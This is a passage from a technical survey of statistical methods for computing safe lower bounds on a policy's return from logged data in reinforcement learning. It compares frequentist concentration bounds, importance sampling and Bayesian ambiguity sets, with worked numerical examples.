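Massart's 1990 proof covered failure probabilities up to one half, which is enough here because δ/S is 0.0025. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) removes this restriction. It bounds how far the estimated share exceeds the true one. The proof above needs the opposite direction, which follows from applying Reeve's result to −v. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses the two-sided form for confidence bands, which replaces δ with δ/2 and would give 0.37 here.

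The smaller ball is a poor confidence region. In the earlier example of a state with 100 equally likely successors and 100 records, about 37 successors never appear in the log. The distance between p̄ and p* is twice the missing probability, or about 0.73. With 100 states the pointwise radius is 0.39, so the ball does not contain the true vector in practically every log, although the bound is still correct in at least 95% of them.

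Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the average p̄·v also works, and gives a penalty of ψ/2 times the range of v, with the same ψ. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, prove that the worst case over a ball of radius ψ never lowers the average by more than this. It lowers the average by less whenever the best successors hold less than ψ/2 of the probability, because the shift must then also take probability from states with lower values. Using the ball also doesn't require knowing the range of v. Substituting the range of the current guess would break the argument, because raising the best state's value could then raise the penalty by more than it raises the average, and the operator would no longer be monotone.

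Petrik and Russell derived a radius close to this one in 2019. They assumed that the value function is monotone, meaning that the order of the states by value is known beforehand, as it may be for inventory levels or stages of a disease. The union bound then has to cover only the S sets of the form "the k worst states", instead of all 2^S sets. For a fixed policy their radius becomes √(2 ln(S²/δ)/n), or 0.42 in the example with 20 states. They used this radius to study the limits of concentration inequalities, and noted that an algorithm relying on it would have to keep its value functions in the assumed order.

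For a policy fixed in advance, both the assumption and the extra factor S are unnecessary. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality covers all the thresholds at once, and the ball contains the worst shift for every possible order, so the bound doesn't require knowing the right one. The paper's appendix also states the result as a limit on the full distance between p̄ and p*, which is false, because the proof covers only the sets of k worst states. In the example with 100 successors, this limit would keep the distance below 0.49 in nearly all logs, but the typical distance is 0.73.

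Changing the shape of a confidence region can also make the lower bound less conservative. Russel and colleagues give each next state a weight, so that the region is narrow in the directions that affect the return and wide elsewhere. They apply the weights to two kinds of set, one that limits the total change in the probabilities and one that limits the change in each probability separately. They tested both on RiverSwim, a small benchmark in which a swimmer struggles upstream towards a large reward, with 100 records for each state and action. At 95% confidence, both kinds of set guaranteed a return of 490 without weights. Weights raised the guaranteed return to 655 for the sets that limit the total change and to 7,156 for those that limit each change separately.

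Behzadian and colleagues, who developed the method further, point out that the weights must not depend on the data used to set the radius, so strictly speaking the method needs a second dataset. They also consider frequentist bounds on probability vectors useful only with quite large samples.

### Penalties based on the variance

Hoeffding's inequality charges for the range of the values, even if the process almost never visits the extremes. Bernstein's inequality charges mainly for their standard deviation σ under the next-state distribution. Its leading term is

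√( 2σ² ln(S/δ) / n ) = σψ,

with ψ the pointwise radius, whereas Hoeffding's penalty is ψ/2 times the range. A standard deviation is never more than half the range, so the leading term is never the larger of the two. The price is a second term, which grows with the range and falls with 1/n. The analyst also has to estimate σ from the log. Maurer and Pontil's version of 2009 allows for that and gives the penalty

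√( 2V ln(2S/δ) / n ) + 7R ln(2S/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the next-state values and R their range.

To compare the methods, take one state among 20 whose log shows all 20 next states equally often. Give these states the values 1, 2, …, 20, so that the estimated average is 10.5, and let δ be 0.05 overall. The lower bounds on the true average are:

| Records | Confidence region | Pointwise ball | Hoeffding penalty | Bernstein penalty |
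|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.35 | 7.43 | 7.21 | 5.39 |
| 1,000 | 8.66 | 9.46 | 9.46 | 9.54 |
| 10,000 | 9.90 | 10.17 | 10.17 | 10.26 |

With 100 records, the second Bernstein term alone lowers the bound by 3.0, so the method gives about the same bound as the confidence region. It gives a tighter bound than the pointwise ball only at around 1,000 records. The values here are spread evenly over their range, and the advantage would be larger if they clustered more tightly.

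Published experiments fit this pattern. Behzadian and colleagues tried Bernstein versions of their regions and saw little difference. Russel and colleagues compared Bernstein and Hoeffding sets on RiverSwim, with 100 records for each state and action. The Bernstein set was no better at either confidence level they tried, and it was worse with optimized weights.

Putting a variance penalty into the Bellman equation creates a further difficulty. The penalty depends on the current estimate of the value function, so the operator may not be monotone, as lemma B requires. Raising the value of an already good next state raises the average, but it also raises the standard deviation. If the variance is small to begin with, the penalty can grow faster than the average.

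Current algorithms deal with this in the form of the penalty. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a tutorial, describes one called VI-LCB, for value iteration with lower confidence bounds. Leaving out a cap at the largest possible value and a tiny correction, its penalty is the larger of

√( cV/n ) and 2c / ((1 − γ)n),

where V is the variance of the current guess and c is a constant times a logarithm. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ). When the first term is the larger, √V is at least 2√(c/n)/(1 − γ). It follows, by differentiating the first term, that a small rise x in the value of a next state with estimated probability p raises the penalty by at most px/2. The discounted average rises by γpx. The operator is therefore monotone as long as γ is at least 1/2, which the tutorial's theorem assumes. Adding the same amount to every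 value leaves the variance alone, so the operator is also a contraction.

### What the theory proves

The strongest results on these penalties concern the search for a good policy. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ask how many records VI-LCB needs before the policy it returns comes within ε of the best possible return. Up to logarithmic factors, the answer is

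S·C / ((1 − γ)³ε²).

The coefficient C measures how well the log covers the best policy. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the best policy would use the pair to how often the log contains it. The paper uses a slightly smaller, clipped version. A log made by the best policy has C = 1. Pairs that the best policy avoids don't count, so the log doesn't need to include bad actions.

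Earlier analyses with Hoeffding penalties had (1 − γ)⁵ in the denominator instead of (1 − γ)³, which at γ = 0.99 means 10,000 times as many records. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the exponent 3. They construct two environments so similar that, with too few records, any method fails in at least one of them with probability 1/8 or more.

Some earlier methods reached the same rate, but only once the log was very large. For the best of those in the discounted setting, the threshold was of order S·C/(1 − γ)⁵. The new result holds for every target accuracy. According to the tutorial, the method can need far fewer records than S²A, the number of entries in a transition model with A actions. It can therefore find a good policy even when its estimate of the whole model is very inaccurate. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), a monograph,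 still describes pessimistic methods of this kind as optimal up to logarithmic factors.

VI-LCB's own output is still not a useful number to report. The tutorial suggests 144 as an example of the constant inside c. For 20 states with 100 records each, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the second term of the penalty is then about 370, although no value in this problem exceeds 10. The cap reduces this to 10, which makes the lower bound zero. Since no reward exceeds 1, the bound stays at zero until the penalty falls below 1, which takes roughly 55,000 records per state. Such constants are chosen to make a proof work. An analyst who wants a bound for one fixed policy does better with the pointwise ball, or with Maurer and Pontil's explicit constants if records are plentiful. The second option still requires checking that the operator is monotone.

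### When the sample counts are random

The formulas so far treat n as fixed, but in a real log the number of visits to a state is random. Whether this matters depends on how the records were generated. In the data model of *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, each record's state and action come from a fixed distribution, independently of the other records, and the next state follows the true transition probabilities. The counts therefore carry no information about the outcomes. The guarantee holds for every possible set of counts, so it also holds on average over them, and the analyst can use the formulas unchanged.

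In a log of continuous runs, however, each outcome determines the next state and so affects how many times each state is recorded. Suppose a factory logs one machine until it breaks. If the log has five records, they must be four survivals followed by a breakdown. The count determines the outcomes, so an inequality for five independent draws does not apply.

One remedy is to imagine that each state has a long list of independent outcomes, fixed before the log began, and that the k-th visit to the state produces the k-th entry. The usual inequality then applies to the first k entries for any fixed k. A log of N records contains at most N visits to any state, so we require the inequality to hold for every k up to N, which replaces ln(S/δ) with ln(SN/δ). With 20 states and 2,000 records, the pointwise radius at n = 100 rises from 0.35 to 0.52, and the radius of the confidence region rises from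 0.63 to 0.74. The correction also keeps the bound valid if an operator stops logging when the results look good, provided that N is a limit set in advance.

The problem is milder when episodes have a fixed number of steps and each step has its own transition probabilities. Each episode then contributes one record per step. Given which episodes were in a particular state at a step, their next states are independent draws, so a fixed policy needs no correction.

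Li and colleagues need a further step because they compute both their values and their policy from the log. They split the episodes into two halves and use the first only to calculate a number of visits that the second will almost certainly reach. They then draw that many records from the second half. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a similar step. Halving the data widens a radius by a factor of 1.41, and the safety margin on the counts widens it a little more.

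### Weighting whole runs

A frequentist can also do without a transition model. Suppose the log consists of m separate runs, and that the policy μ that produced them chose its actions with known probabilities. Give each run the weight

w = π(a₀|s₀)/μ(a₀|s₀) · π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁) · …,

with one factor per step, where π(a|s) is the probability that π takes action a in state s. The probability of a run is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so the average of w times the run's return has the expected return of π as its expected value. This is importance sampling.

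The weighted returns are independent draws with a fixed expected value, so a concentration inequality for a single average gives a lower bound on that value. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh developed this approach in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). Petrik and Russell cite the paper as a precedent but say that such methods do not readily extend to optimizing the policy.

This approach needs no union bound over states, and random visit counts don't affect its validity because the runs are the independent samples. The state description can be incomplete, as long as both policies act only on what the log records. The bound would still be invalid if the environment changed on deployment, for example if a mechanic's unrecorded visits stopped. If μ never takes some action that π would take, the weighted average misses the runs that contain it. When rewards are never negative,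 this can only lower the average's expected value, so the bound stays valid.

These bounds require many more runs as the runs get longer. Suppose the operator of the machine chose between full and half speed by tossing a coin each morning, and the policy under review always runs at full speed. Over ten days, only one run in 1,024 consists entirely of full-speed days. That run gets weight 1,024 and all the others get 0. If the return of a run lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 157 million runs to bring a 95% lower bound to within 0.1 of the average, and each additional day multiplies this by four. Bernstein's inequality needs about 630,000, and each additional day doubles it. If the operator had instead chosen full speed on 90% of days, the largest weight over ten days would be 2.9, and Hoeffding's inequality would need only about 1,200 runs.

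In a discounted problem with rewards that are never negative, the analyst can cut the runs short, since dropping later rewards only lowers the bound. But at γ = 0.9, rewards after the tenth day can make up 35% of the largest possible return. Bringing this share below 1% takes runs of 44 days, and a coin-tossing operator then produces weights of about 18 trillion. The model-based bound avoids such weights by pooling every full-speed day in the log, whatever happened on the days around it. This requires assuming that the state description is complete.

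One way to improve the bound is to weight the reward on day t by only the factors up to day t, so early rewards can have small weights even in long runs. Thomas and colleagues also cut off very large weighted returns at a threshold. If returns are never negative, this too can only lower the expected value, and it greatly reduces the range that the inequality has to allow for. The cut-off works well when large weights are rare and contribute little, but it doesn't help with the coin-tossing log, where every nonzero weight is 1,024 and a cut-off at 100 would discard most of the return.

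Replacing the product of ratios with a single ratio addresses the horizon problem more directly. The expected return of π depends only on how often π visits each state and takes each action there, so it is enough to weight each record by that frequency divided by the frequency in the log. This is the ratio that defines C above, with π in place of the best policy, and it does not compound from day to day. However, the unknown transition probabilities, which cancelled out of the product and left only action probabilities, do affect the visit frequencies under π. A valid interval therefore has to allow for the error in estimating the visit frequencies.

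## Computing a Bayesian lower bound

The Bayesian calculation again starts with a policy π that somebody wants to deploy and a permitted failure probability δ, but it also requires a prior. It is simpler than the frequentist calculation because the analyst can assign probabilities to the return itself.

1. Combine the prior with the log to get the posterior for the transition probabilities.
2. Draw M complete transition models from the posterior.
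3. For each draw, solve the ordinary Bellman equation for π and average the values over the starting states. This gives M possible returns.
4. Sort the returns and report the one a share δ of the way up from the bottom.

The calculation needs no ambiguity set. As M grows, the result approaches the posterior δ-quantile of π's return, which is the value that the return falls below with posterior probability δ. No Bayesian safe lower bound for π can be higher than this quantile, because the return falls below any higher number with posterior probability greater than δ.

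With nine survivals in ten days and a uniform prior, the machine's survival probability q has a 5% posterior probability of being below 0.636. The return rises with q, so the 5% posterior quantile of the return is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.636) = 2.34, compared with the exact frequentist bound of 2.20. The uniform prior has the same effect as adding one survival and one breakdown to the log. Adding only the breakdown would give exactly the frequentist bound.

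Since every draw is a complete model, the calculation keeps any links between states. In the introduction's example, where one unknown number p affects two states in opposite directions, every draw gives a return of 0.25, so the bound is 0.25, compared with −0.25 from the rectangular set. Independent errors also average out. If a factory has 20 such machines, each with its own log of nine survivals in ten days, and the process starts with one of them picked at random, the expected return is the average of 20 independent unknowns, and its 5% posterior quantile is about 3.97.

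### How many draws are enough

Given the log, a Bayesian can treat the true model as one more draw from the posterior. The policy's return in that model is then equally likely to take any of the M + 1 possible ranks among the M simulated returns, so it lies below the k-th smallest with probability k/(M + 1). With 1,000 draws and δ = 0.05, the 50th smallest return is too high with probability 50/1,001, just under 5%. Nineteen draws are enough if the analyst reports the smallest return, which is too high with probability 1/20.

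This probability averages over simulations as well as over models. In nearly half of all simulations with 1,000 draws, the 50th smallest return lies above the true posterior quantile. To make this rare, an analyst has to report a smaller return. The k-th smallest return is above the quantile only if fewer than k draws fall below the quantile, and the number of draws below it follows a binomial distribution with M trials and probability δ. With 1,000 draws, this number averages 50 and is 38 or less in about 4% of simulations, so the 39th smallest return is at or below the true quantile in at least 95% of simulations. With fewer than 59 draws, even the smallest return does not meet this 95% standard. With 100,000 draws, the analyst would report about the 4,887th smallest return instead of the 5,000th, so the correction hardly matters.

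Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the number of draws that puts an estimated quantile within ε of the true one with probability 1 − ζ. For small ε it is

ln(2/ζ) / (2η²ε²),

where η is the posterior density at the quantile. For the machine's return η is about 0.14, so an accuracy of 0.05 with 95% probability takes about 39,000 draws. A normal approximation gives a tenth of that. The formula is cautious because it comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality, which covers every quantile at once. The rank correction doesn't require knowing the density.

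### Why optimizing the policy is harder

Under the percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor studied for Markov decision processes in 2010, the best policy is the one whose return has the highest posterior δ-quantile. This quantile is easy to calculate for one policy or compare across a few. But a process with 20 states and four actions in each has about a trillion deterministic policies, too many to evaluate one by one.

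An ordinary Markov decision process has just as many policies, but dynamic programming avoids searching through them. Once the values of the next states are known, the best action in a state doesn't depend on what the policy does elsewhere. Under the percentile criterion, it can depend on the policy's actions in other states. Suppose a process lasts one step and starts in one of two states with probability 1/2 each. In both states, a safe action earns 0.8. A risky action has a mean reward of 1 with posterior probability 97% and 0 with probability 3%, independently in the two states. The 5% quantile of the return is 0.8 if the policy takes the safe action in both states and 0.9 if it takes the risky action in one. If it takes the risky action in both, the chance that at least one has a mean reward of 0 is 5.9%, and the quantile drops to 0.5. The best action in one state therefore depends on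 the action in the other, even though the process never moves between them. If the two risky actions had the same unknown mean reward, taking both would be best, with a quantile of 1.

Lobo and colleagues state that optimizing the percentile criterion is NP-hard. Ambiguity sets make the problem manageable by replacing the quantile with a lower bound that dynamic programming can maximize one state at a time.

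### The credible ball

The simplest Bayesian set, which Petrik and Russell call BCI, is a ball around the posterior mean of the transition vector. Its radius is the smallest for which the true vector lies outside the ball with posterior probability below δ/(SA), where A is the number of actions. To find the radius, the analyst draws vectors from the posterior, measures their distances from the mean and sorts them. The robust Bellman equation then gives the bound, as in the frequentist case.

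If each transition vector is allowed a failure probability of δ/(SA), the bounds hold for all policies at once. For the single policy that the method returns, δ/S is enough, because that policy is fixed given the log and its return depends on only S transition vectors, one per state. With 20 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, the permitted failure probability per vector rises from 0.0625% to 0.25%. States with known transition probabilities, such as the broken machine, do not need a share of δ.

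For the machine, the credible ball covers survival probabilities from 0.636 to 1, so the bound is 2.34, the same as the posterior quantile. With more than two possible next states, the ball usually gives a lower bound. In an example from Lobo and colleagues, a state leads to three end states that pay 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and the posterior is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1). At 80% confidence, the ball has a radius of 0.277 and gives a bound of about 0.02. The posterior quantile is 0.15. (They print 0.17, an error that a simulation with 100 draws could easily produce.)

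Most of this radius reflects uncertainty about how the probability divides between the first two end states. This division doesn't affect the return because both states give the same reward, but the worst-case calculation can use the whole radius to move probability to the bad state. Merging the two equivalent states before building the ball raises the bound to 0.13.

### A half-space for one value function

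For a known value function v, the tightest bound on the average next-state value is g(v), the posterior quantile of p·v. Lobo and colleagues obtain it as a worst case over the set of all probability vectors with

p·v ≥ g(v).

This set consists of the valid probability vectors that lie in a half-space, meaning on one side of a plane. The minimum of p·v over this set is g(v).

The half-space is also a credible region, because it contains the true vector with at least the required posterior probability, and it gives the tightest possible bound. The ball's bound is therefore conservative because the ball's shape does not depend on v, not because the ball is a credible region.

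The intersection of the half-spaces for all value functions can fail to give a safe bound. Suppose the posterior contains three models for the probabilities of three next states:

| Posterior probability | Transition vector |
|---|---|
| 94% | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) |
| 3% | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) |
| 3% | (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) |

For the values (0, 1, 1), the average is 0.9 unless the second model is true, so the 5% quantile is 0.9. For the values (1, 0, 1), the 5% quantile is also 0.9. The two half-spaces limit the probabilities of the first and second next states to 0.1 each, which leaves at least 0.8 for the third. The intersection therefore gives a bound of at least 0.8 for the values (0, 0, 1). But the average for these values is only 0.4 in the second and third models, which have a combined probability of 6%, so the correct 5% quantile is 0.4.

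This happens because the worst case over any fixed set obeys an inequality that quantiles need not. The worst case for the sum of two value functions is at least the sum of their separate worst cases. Here the first two value functions sum to (1, 1, 2), which has a quantile of 1.4, while their separate quantiles add up to 1.8. Therefore, no single set can match the quantile for every value function.

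### Gupta's smallest convex set

In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gupta examines when the same set can be used for every value function. He studies single decisions whose constraints must hold for every distribution in a set. Applied to a transition vector, his Bayesian guarantee is pointwise, meaning that for each value function v separately, the worst-case average of v over the set must be at or below its true average with posterior probability 1 − δ. He looks for the smallest convex set with this guarantee, one contained in every other convex set that has it.

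He proves that a smallest set exists exactly when the quantile is concave in the value function, as a worst case is. With two next states and a Dirichlet posterior, a smallest set always exists, and it is the interval between the δ and 1 − δ quantiles. For the machine, this interval is 0.636 to 0.967. It contains the true q with probability only 90%, but it is still safe at the 95% level because only one end of the interval is the worst case for any given value function. With three or more next states, some Dirichlet posteriors have no smallest set.

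The difficulty disappears as the log grows. Under mild conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution, and the δ-quantile of p·v approaches its mean minus z standard deviations, where z is 1.64 for δ = 5%. This limiting function is concave in v, as required, so in the limit the smallest set is an ellipsoid of radius z, measured in posterior standard deviations.

A credible region that holds the true vector with the same probability must be larger. Gupta proves that its radius in at least one direction must be almost √χ² or more, where χ² is the 1 − δ quantile of the chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. Here S is the number of next states, and only S − 1 of their probabilities are free because they sum to 1. With 20 next states and δ = 5%, the larger radius is 5.5 and the smaller is 1.64. Shrinking the larger to the smaller would take about eleven times as many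 records.

The gap comes from the number of dimensions. Draws from a standard normal distribution in 19 dimensions typically lie about √19, or 4.4, from the center, so a region must extend further than that to contain 95% of them. But along any single direction, only 5% of the draws lie more than 1.64 below the center. Lobo and colleagues extend the result to Markov decision processes. The ratio is inverted in one sentence of their text but correct in their theorem.

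The ratio is smaller at the levels a sequential problem needs. When 20 states share δ = 5% equally, each gets 0.25%. The radii are then 6.4 and 2.8, so the ratio falls from 3.3 to 2.3. The theorem also holds for some direction, which may not be the one that matters for the return. The half-space for v, for example, is a credible region, but it is large only in directions that don't affect the bound.

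Gupta finds the same excess size for frequentist confidence regions, but this doesn't mean that frequentist guarantees require larger sets in general. His frequentist guarantee is uniform, with "for all decisions" inside the probability, while his Bayesian guarantee is pointwise. For a policy fixed in advance, the pointwise ball has a frequentist guarantee even though it isn't a confidence region.

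For logs of ordinary size, Gupta constructs sets from bounds on the quantile that do have the right curvature. One set uses only the posterior mean and covariance and works for any posterior. It lowers the average by √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations, or 4.4 for δ = 5%. The other set is for Dirichlet posteriors and limits the relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For the machine, these sets give bounds of 1.53 and 1.80 respectively, compared with 2.34 from the posterior quantile.

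As the log grows, the sizes of both sets relative to the smallest one approach constants that do not depend on the number of states. Gupta calls such sets near-optimal, but the constants do depend on δ:

| Set | Relative size at 5% | Relative size at 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and covariance | 2.65 | 7.1 |
| Relative entropy | 1.49 | 1.23 |
| Credible ellipsoid, 20 next states | 3.3 | 2.3 |

Once δ is split among 20 states, the set based on the mean and covariance is larger than the credible region it was meant to improve on, so it is a poor choice. The relative-entropy set gets closer to the smallest set as the permitted failure probability falls.

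### RSVF step by step

Petrik and Russell's RSVF instead builds an ambiguity set only for the value functions that arise. A set is safe for a value function v if it contains at least one vector p with p·v ≤ g(v). The algorithm keeps a list of value functions that starts with a single guess.

1. For each state and action, and for each v on the list, compute g(v) at level δ/(SA) from posterior draws.
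2. Find the smallest ball that touches the low side of every plane, choosing its center as well as its radius. This is a linear program.
3. Solve the robust Markov decision process with these balls to get a policy and its robust value function v̂.
4. Check, for every state and action, whether the ball also touches the low side of the plane for v̂. If all of them do, return the policy and the bound. Otherwise add v̂ to the list and go back to step 1.

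The rule in step 2 can allow more than one vector. In the first round there is only one plane, so a ball of radius zero around any vector on its low side satisfies the rule. One such vector assigns probability 1 to the worst state. The result is safe whichever vector the program returns, but it is tight only if the vector lies on the plane. An implementation therefore needs a way to break ties, such as taking the vector nearest to the posterior mean.

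RSVF may never stop, since each new set can produce a value function for which that set is unsafe. Petrik and Russell suggest limiting the number of rounds and then switching to credible balls for the states and actions that fail the check. Switching changes v̂, and a set that passed at the old v̂ may fail at the new one, so the analyst has to solve the problem again and repeat the check. This process must end because a credible ball is safe for every value function and never needs another check, and there are only SA sets to replace.

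### The posterior-quantile operator

Lobo and colleagues avoid the search for a set by putting the quantile directly into the Bellman equation. For a fixed deterministic policy, their operator is

(T̂v)(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ · g(v),

where g(v) is now the posterior quantile of p·v for state s and action π(s), at level α = δ/S. To optimize the policy, the operator takes the best action in each state. The analyst computes g(v) by averaging v under each drawn transition vector and picking the right rank.

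The operator is monotone because raising some values of v can't lower its average under any draw, and so can't lower the quantile. Adding a constant c to every value raises every average by c and every output by γc. Together, these properties make the operator a contraction, so repeated updates converge to a fixed point v̂. This convergence is not guaranteed for RSVF.

Lemma A shows that the fixed point is safe.

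1. Fix the log. The value function v̂ is then a constant, and only the true transition probabilities are random.
2. By the definition of the quantile, in any one state the true average p*·v̂ falls below g(v̂) with posterior probability at most δ/S.
3. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ this doesn't happen in any state. Then T̂v̂ ≤ Tv̂, where T is the policy's Bellman operator under the true transition probabilities.
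4. Lemma A gives v̂ ≤ v in every state.

The proof also covers the policy that the optimizing version returns, because that policy is fixed given the log. It does not cover randomized policies, although Lobo and colleagues state the result for them too. Their operator takes a separate quantile for each action and then averages the quantiles. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between two independent actions, each of which earns 1 with posterior probability 97% and 0 otherwise. Both 5% quantiles are 1, so the operator gives a bound of 1, but this is too high with probability 5.9%, which exceeds the 5% allowed. Taking the quantile after averaging over the actions gives a valid bound for a fixed randomized policy.

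The operator corresponds to a robust Markov decision process whose ambiguity sets are the half-spaces for v̂. Each set gives the tightest possible bound for its own state, but the bound on the return can still be far too low. In the factory with 20 machines, each machine's share of the failure probability is 0.25%. The 0.25% quantile of q is 0.456, which gives a bound of 1.70, while the posterior quantile of the return is 3.97. The gap comes from assuming that q is near the bottom of its posterior for all 20 machines at once.

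Lobo and colleagues give an upper limit on this loss, measured as the gap between the computed bound and the best δ-quantile that any policy could achieve. The gap is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest difference, over states and actions, between the δ/S and 1 − (1 − δ)/S posterior quantiles of the one-step update at v̂. In the factory example, the limit is 7.8 and the actual gap is 2.27. The limit shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records in the log.

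They also offer a faster version that treats the posterior as normal, so each update needs only a mean and a covariance. This approximation can be unsafe when the logs are short. For the machine, it gives a lower bound of 2.48, which has a 7% chance of being too high instead of the intended 5%.

A normal distribution also allows negative transition probabilities, which can make the operator non-monotone. Suppose the posterior over the transition probabilities to 20 next states is Dirichlet(6, …, 6) and the level is 0.25%. If one next state has value 1 and the others have value 0, the average next-state value has mean 0.050 and standard deviation 0.020, so the normal formula gives a quantile of about −0.006. Raising that one state's value from 0 to 1 therefore lowers the output from 0 to about −0.006. The general convergence proof no longer applies, so the updates may not converge to a fixed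 point.

### Too few draws in the tail

Set-based methods need quantiles much further into the tail than a direct calculation. With 20 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, the level for each state-action pair is 0.05/80, or 0.0625%. A set of 1,000 draws contains, on average, fewer than one draw below that quantile, and more than half of such sets contain none.

The lowest value the analyst can then report is the smallest draw. For a value function fixed beforehand, that draw is too high with probability 1/1,001, which adds up to 8% over 80 pairs. Reducing the total to 5% would take 1,599 draws. The analyst would need about 11,800 draws for the smallest to be at or below the true quantile for all 80 pairs in 95% of simulations.

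Published experiments come close to this limit. Petrik and Russell use 1,000 draws for each state and action. One of their problems models a growing population with 20 states and two actions, and they compute its bound at 90% confidence. Dividing the remaining 10% among the 40 state-action pairs gives each pair a level of 0.25%, so on average only 2.5 draws lie below the quantile.

Even these counts are too favorable, because RSVF and the posterior-quantile operator use the same draws to find v̂ and to check it. The argument about ranks requires v̂ to be fixed before the draws are made, but here v̂ depends on them. This is a smaller version of the frequentist problem with a value function that depends on the log.

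The analyst can avoid both problems by using the sets only to choose the policy, then computing the posterior quantile of that policy's return directly, using only new draws from the same posterior. The rank correction applies because the policy is fixed before the new draws. The quantile's level is δ instead of δ/(SA), so about 50 of 1,000 sampled returns fall below it. Apart from simulation error, the result is never lower than a valid bound from the sets. For the 20 machines, it is 3.97, compared with 1.70 from the sets.

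### Other ways to use the posterior

The posterior-quantile operator is a nested risk measure, meaning it applies a measure of risk at every step instead of once to the total return. Another option, which Lobo and colleagues mention as future work, is conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst fraction α of the posterior. It is never higher than the quantile at the same level, so it is also safe. Because it is concave in the value function, one fixed convex set reproduces it for every value function. With M equally weighted draws, this set contains every weighted average of the drawn vectors in which no draw has a weight above 1/(αM). An ordinary robust solver can use the set without updating it for each v̂.

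Averaging the tail below the quantile gives a smaller bound for the machine, 2.06 instead of 2.34. It also needs more draws, because the average depends on the whole tail.

Bayesian risk Markov decision processes, which Lin, Ren and Zhou proposed in 2022, also nest a risk measure over the posterior. These processes update the posterior with the transitions observed while the policy runs, so their values describe a decision-maker who keeps learning after deployment. A risk level of 5% at each step is not a 5% failure probability for the whole return, and the proof above uses the union bound to connect the two.

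Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025) use relative entropy to construct posterior-based sets of distributions for single decisions. One set is a ball around the posterior predictive distribution, which is the average of the posterior's models. The other contains the distributions whose average divergence from those models is within a limit. To get a safe lower bound on a discounted return from either set, an analyst would still have to choose the set's size so that the condition of lemma A holds in every state with total probability 1 − δ.

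## How far apart the bounds are on the same data

Two analysts with the same log can report very different lower bounds, often for reasons other than the choice between Bayesian and frequentist methods. A small example separates the causes.

### Three outcomes, 18 records

The example from Lobo and colleagues has three end states, which pay 0.25, 0.25 and −1. Its posterior is what a uniform prior gives after a log of 18 records, with nine of each good outcome and none of the bad one, so the frequentist methods can use the same log. If u is the probability of the bad outcome, the expected return is 0.25 − 1.25u. The permitted failure probability δ is 20%, and the analyst doesn't have to divide it among transition vectors because there is only one. The last column of the table is for a log ten times as long, again with no bad outcomes.

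| Method | Guarantee | 18 records | 180 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated model | none | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Posterior quantile | Bayesian | 0.153 | 0.239 |
| Exact binomial bound | frequentist | 0.143 | 0.239 |
| Credible ball | Bayesian | −0.003 | 0.182 |
| Pointwise ball | frequentist | −0.014 | 0.166 |
| Confidence region | frequentist | −0.134 | 0.129 |
| Bernstein penalty | frequentist | −0.145 | 0.212 |

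The posterior for u is Beta(1, 20), so u exceeds 1 − 0.2^(1/20) = 0.077 with probability 20%. The posterior quantile is therefore 0.25 − 1.25 × 0.077 = 0.153. The exact binomial bound uses u = 1 − 0.2^(1/18) = 0.086, the value at which 20% of logs would contain no bad outcome.

The worst case in each of the three sets moves probability equal to half the set's radius from a good outcome to the bad one. The pointwise ball has a radius of √(2 ln(1/0.2)/18) = 0.42, so the amount moved is 0.21. The confidence region must also cover all six nontrivial subsets of the outcomes, which raises the radius to 0.61 and the amount moved to 0.31. The credible ball has a radius of 0.31 around the posterior mean. Lobo and colleagues report a radius of 0.277 for it, which puts the bound at about 0.02 instead of just below zero, but they estimated the radius from only 100 posterior draws.

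Switching from the posterior quantile to the exact binomial bound lowers the bound by only 0.010. Replacing the exact binomial bound with the pointwise ball lowers it by 0.157, although the guarantee is the same. The inequality behind the ball has to hold for every possible distribution, including an even split between good and bad outcomes, where averages vary most, so the bad outcome's absence from the data does not tighten the bound. The confidence region covers every direction, which lowers the bound by a further 0.120. For the Bayesian, going from the posterior quantile to the credible ball lowers the bound by 0.157, nearly all of it because the ball also covers uncertainty about the irrelevant split between the two good outcomes.

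Behzadian and colleagues use the same posterior to show how a better-shaped ball can improve the bound. Their optimized ball weights errors in the two good outcomes a quarter as heavily as errors in the bad one. They report that this raises the bound from −0.06 to 0.16. The 0.16 is too high, because a set that contains the true model with 80% posterior probability can't give a bound above the posterior quantile of 0.153. An exact calculation with their weights gives about 0.08, which is still a large improvement on −0.003. Merging the two good outcomes gives a higher bound of 0.13.

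The small difference between the Bayesian and frequentist results depends on the prior. If the log had 20 categories of good outcome instead of two, a uniform prior would count as 20 extra good records instead of two, and the posterior quantile would rise to 0.198, while the binomial bound would stay at 0.143.

More data narrows the gap between the exact methods and the balls only slowly. With ten times as many records, the exact binomial bound's distance from the estimated return falls by a factor of almost ten, from 0.107 to 0.011, while the pointwise ball's falls by a factor of √10, from 0.264 to 0.084. The Bernstein penalty does much better on the longer log because its variance term is zero when every record has the same value. On the short log, its second term alone makes it the worst method in the table. These differences would be smaller if bad outcomes were common, since the exact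 bounds' distance from the estimate would then also shrink with the square root of the number of records.

### One transition in simulation

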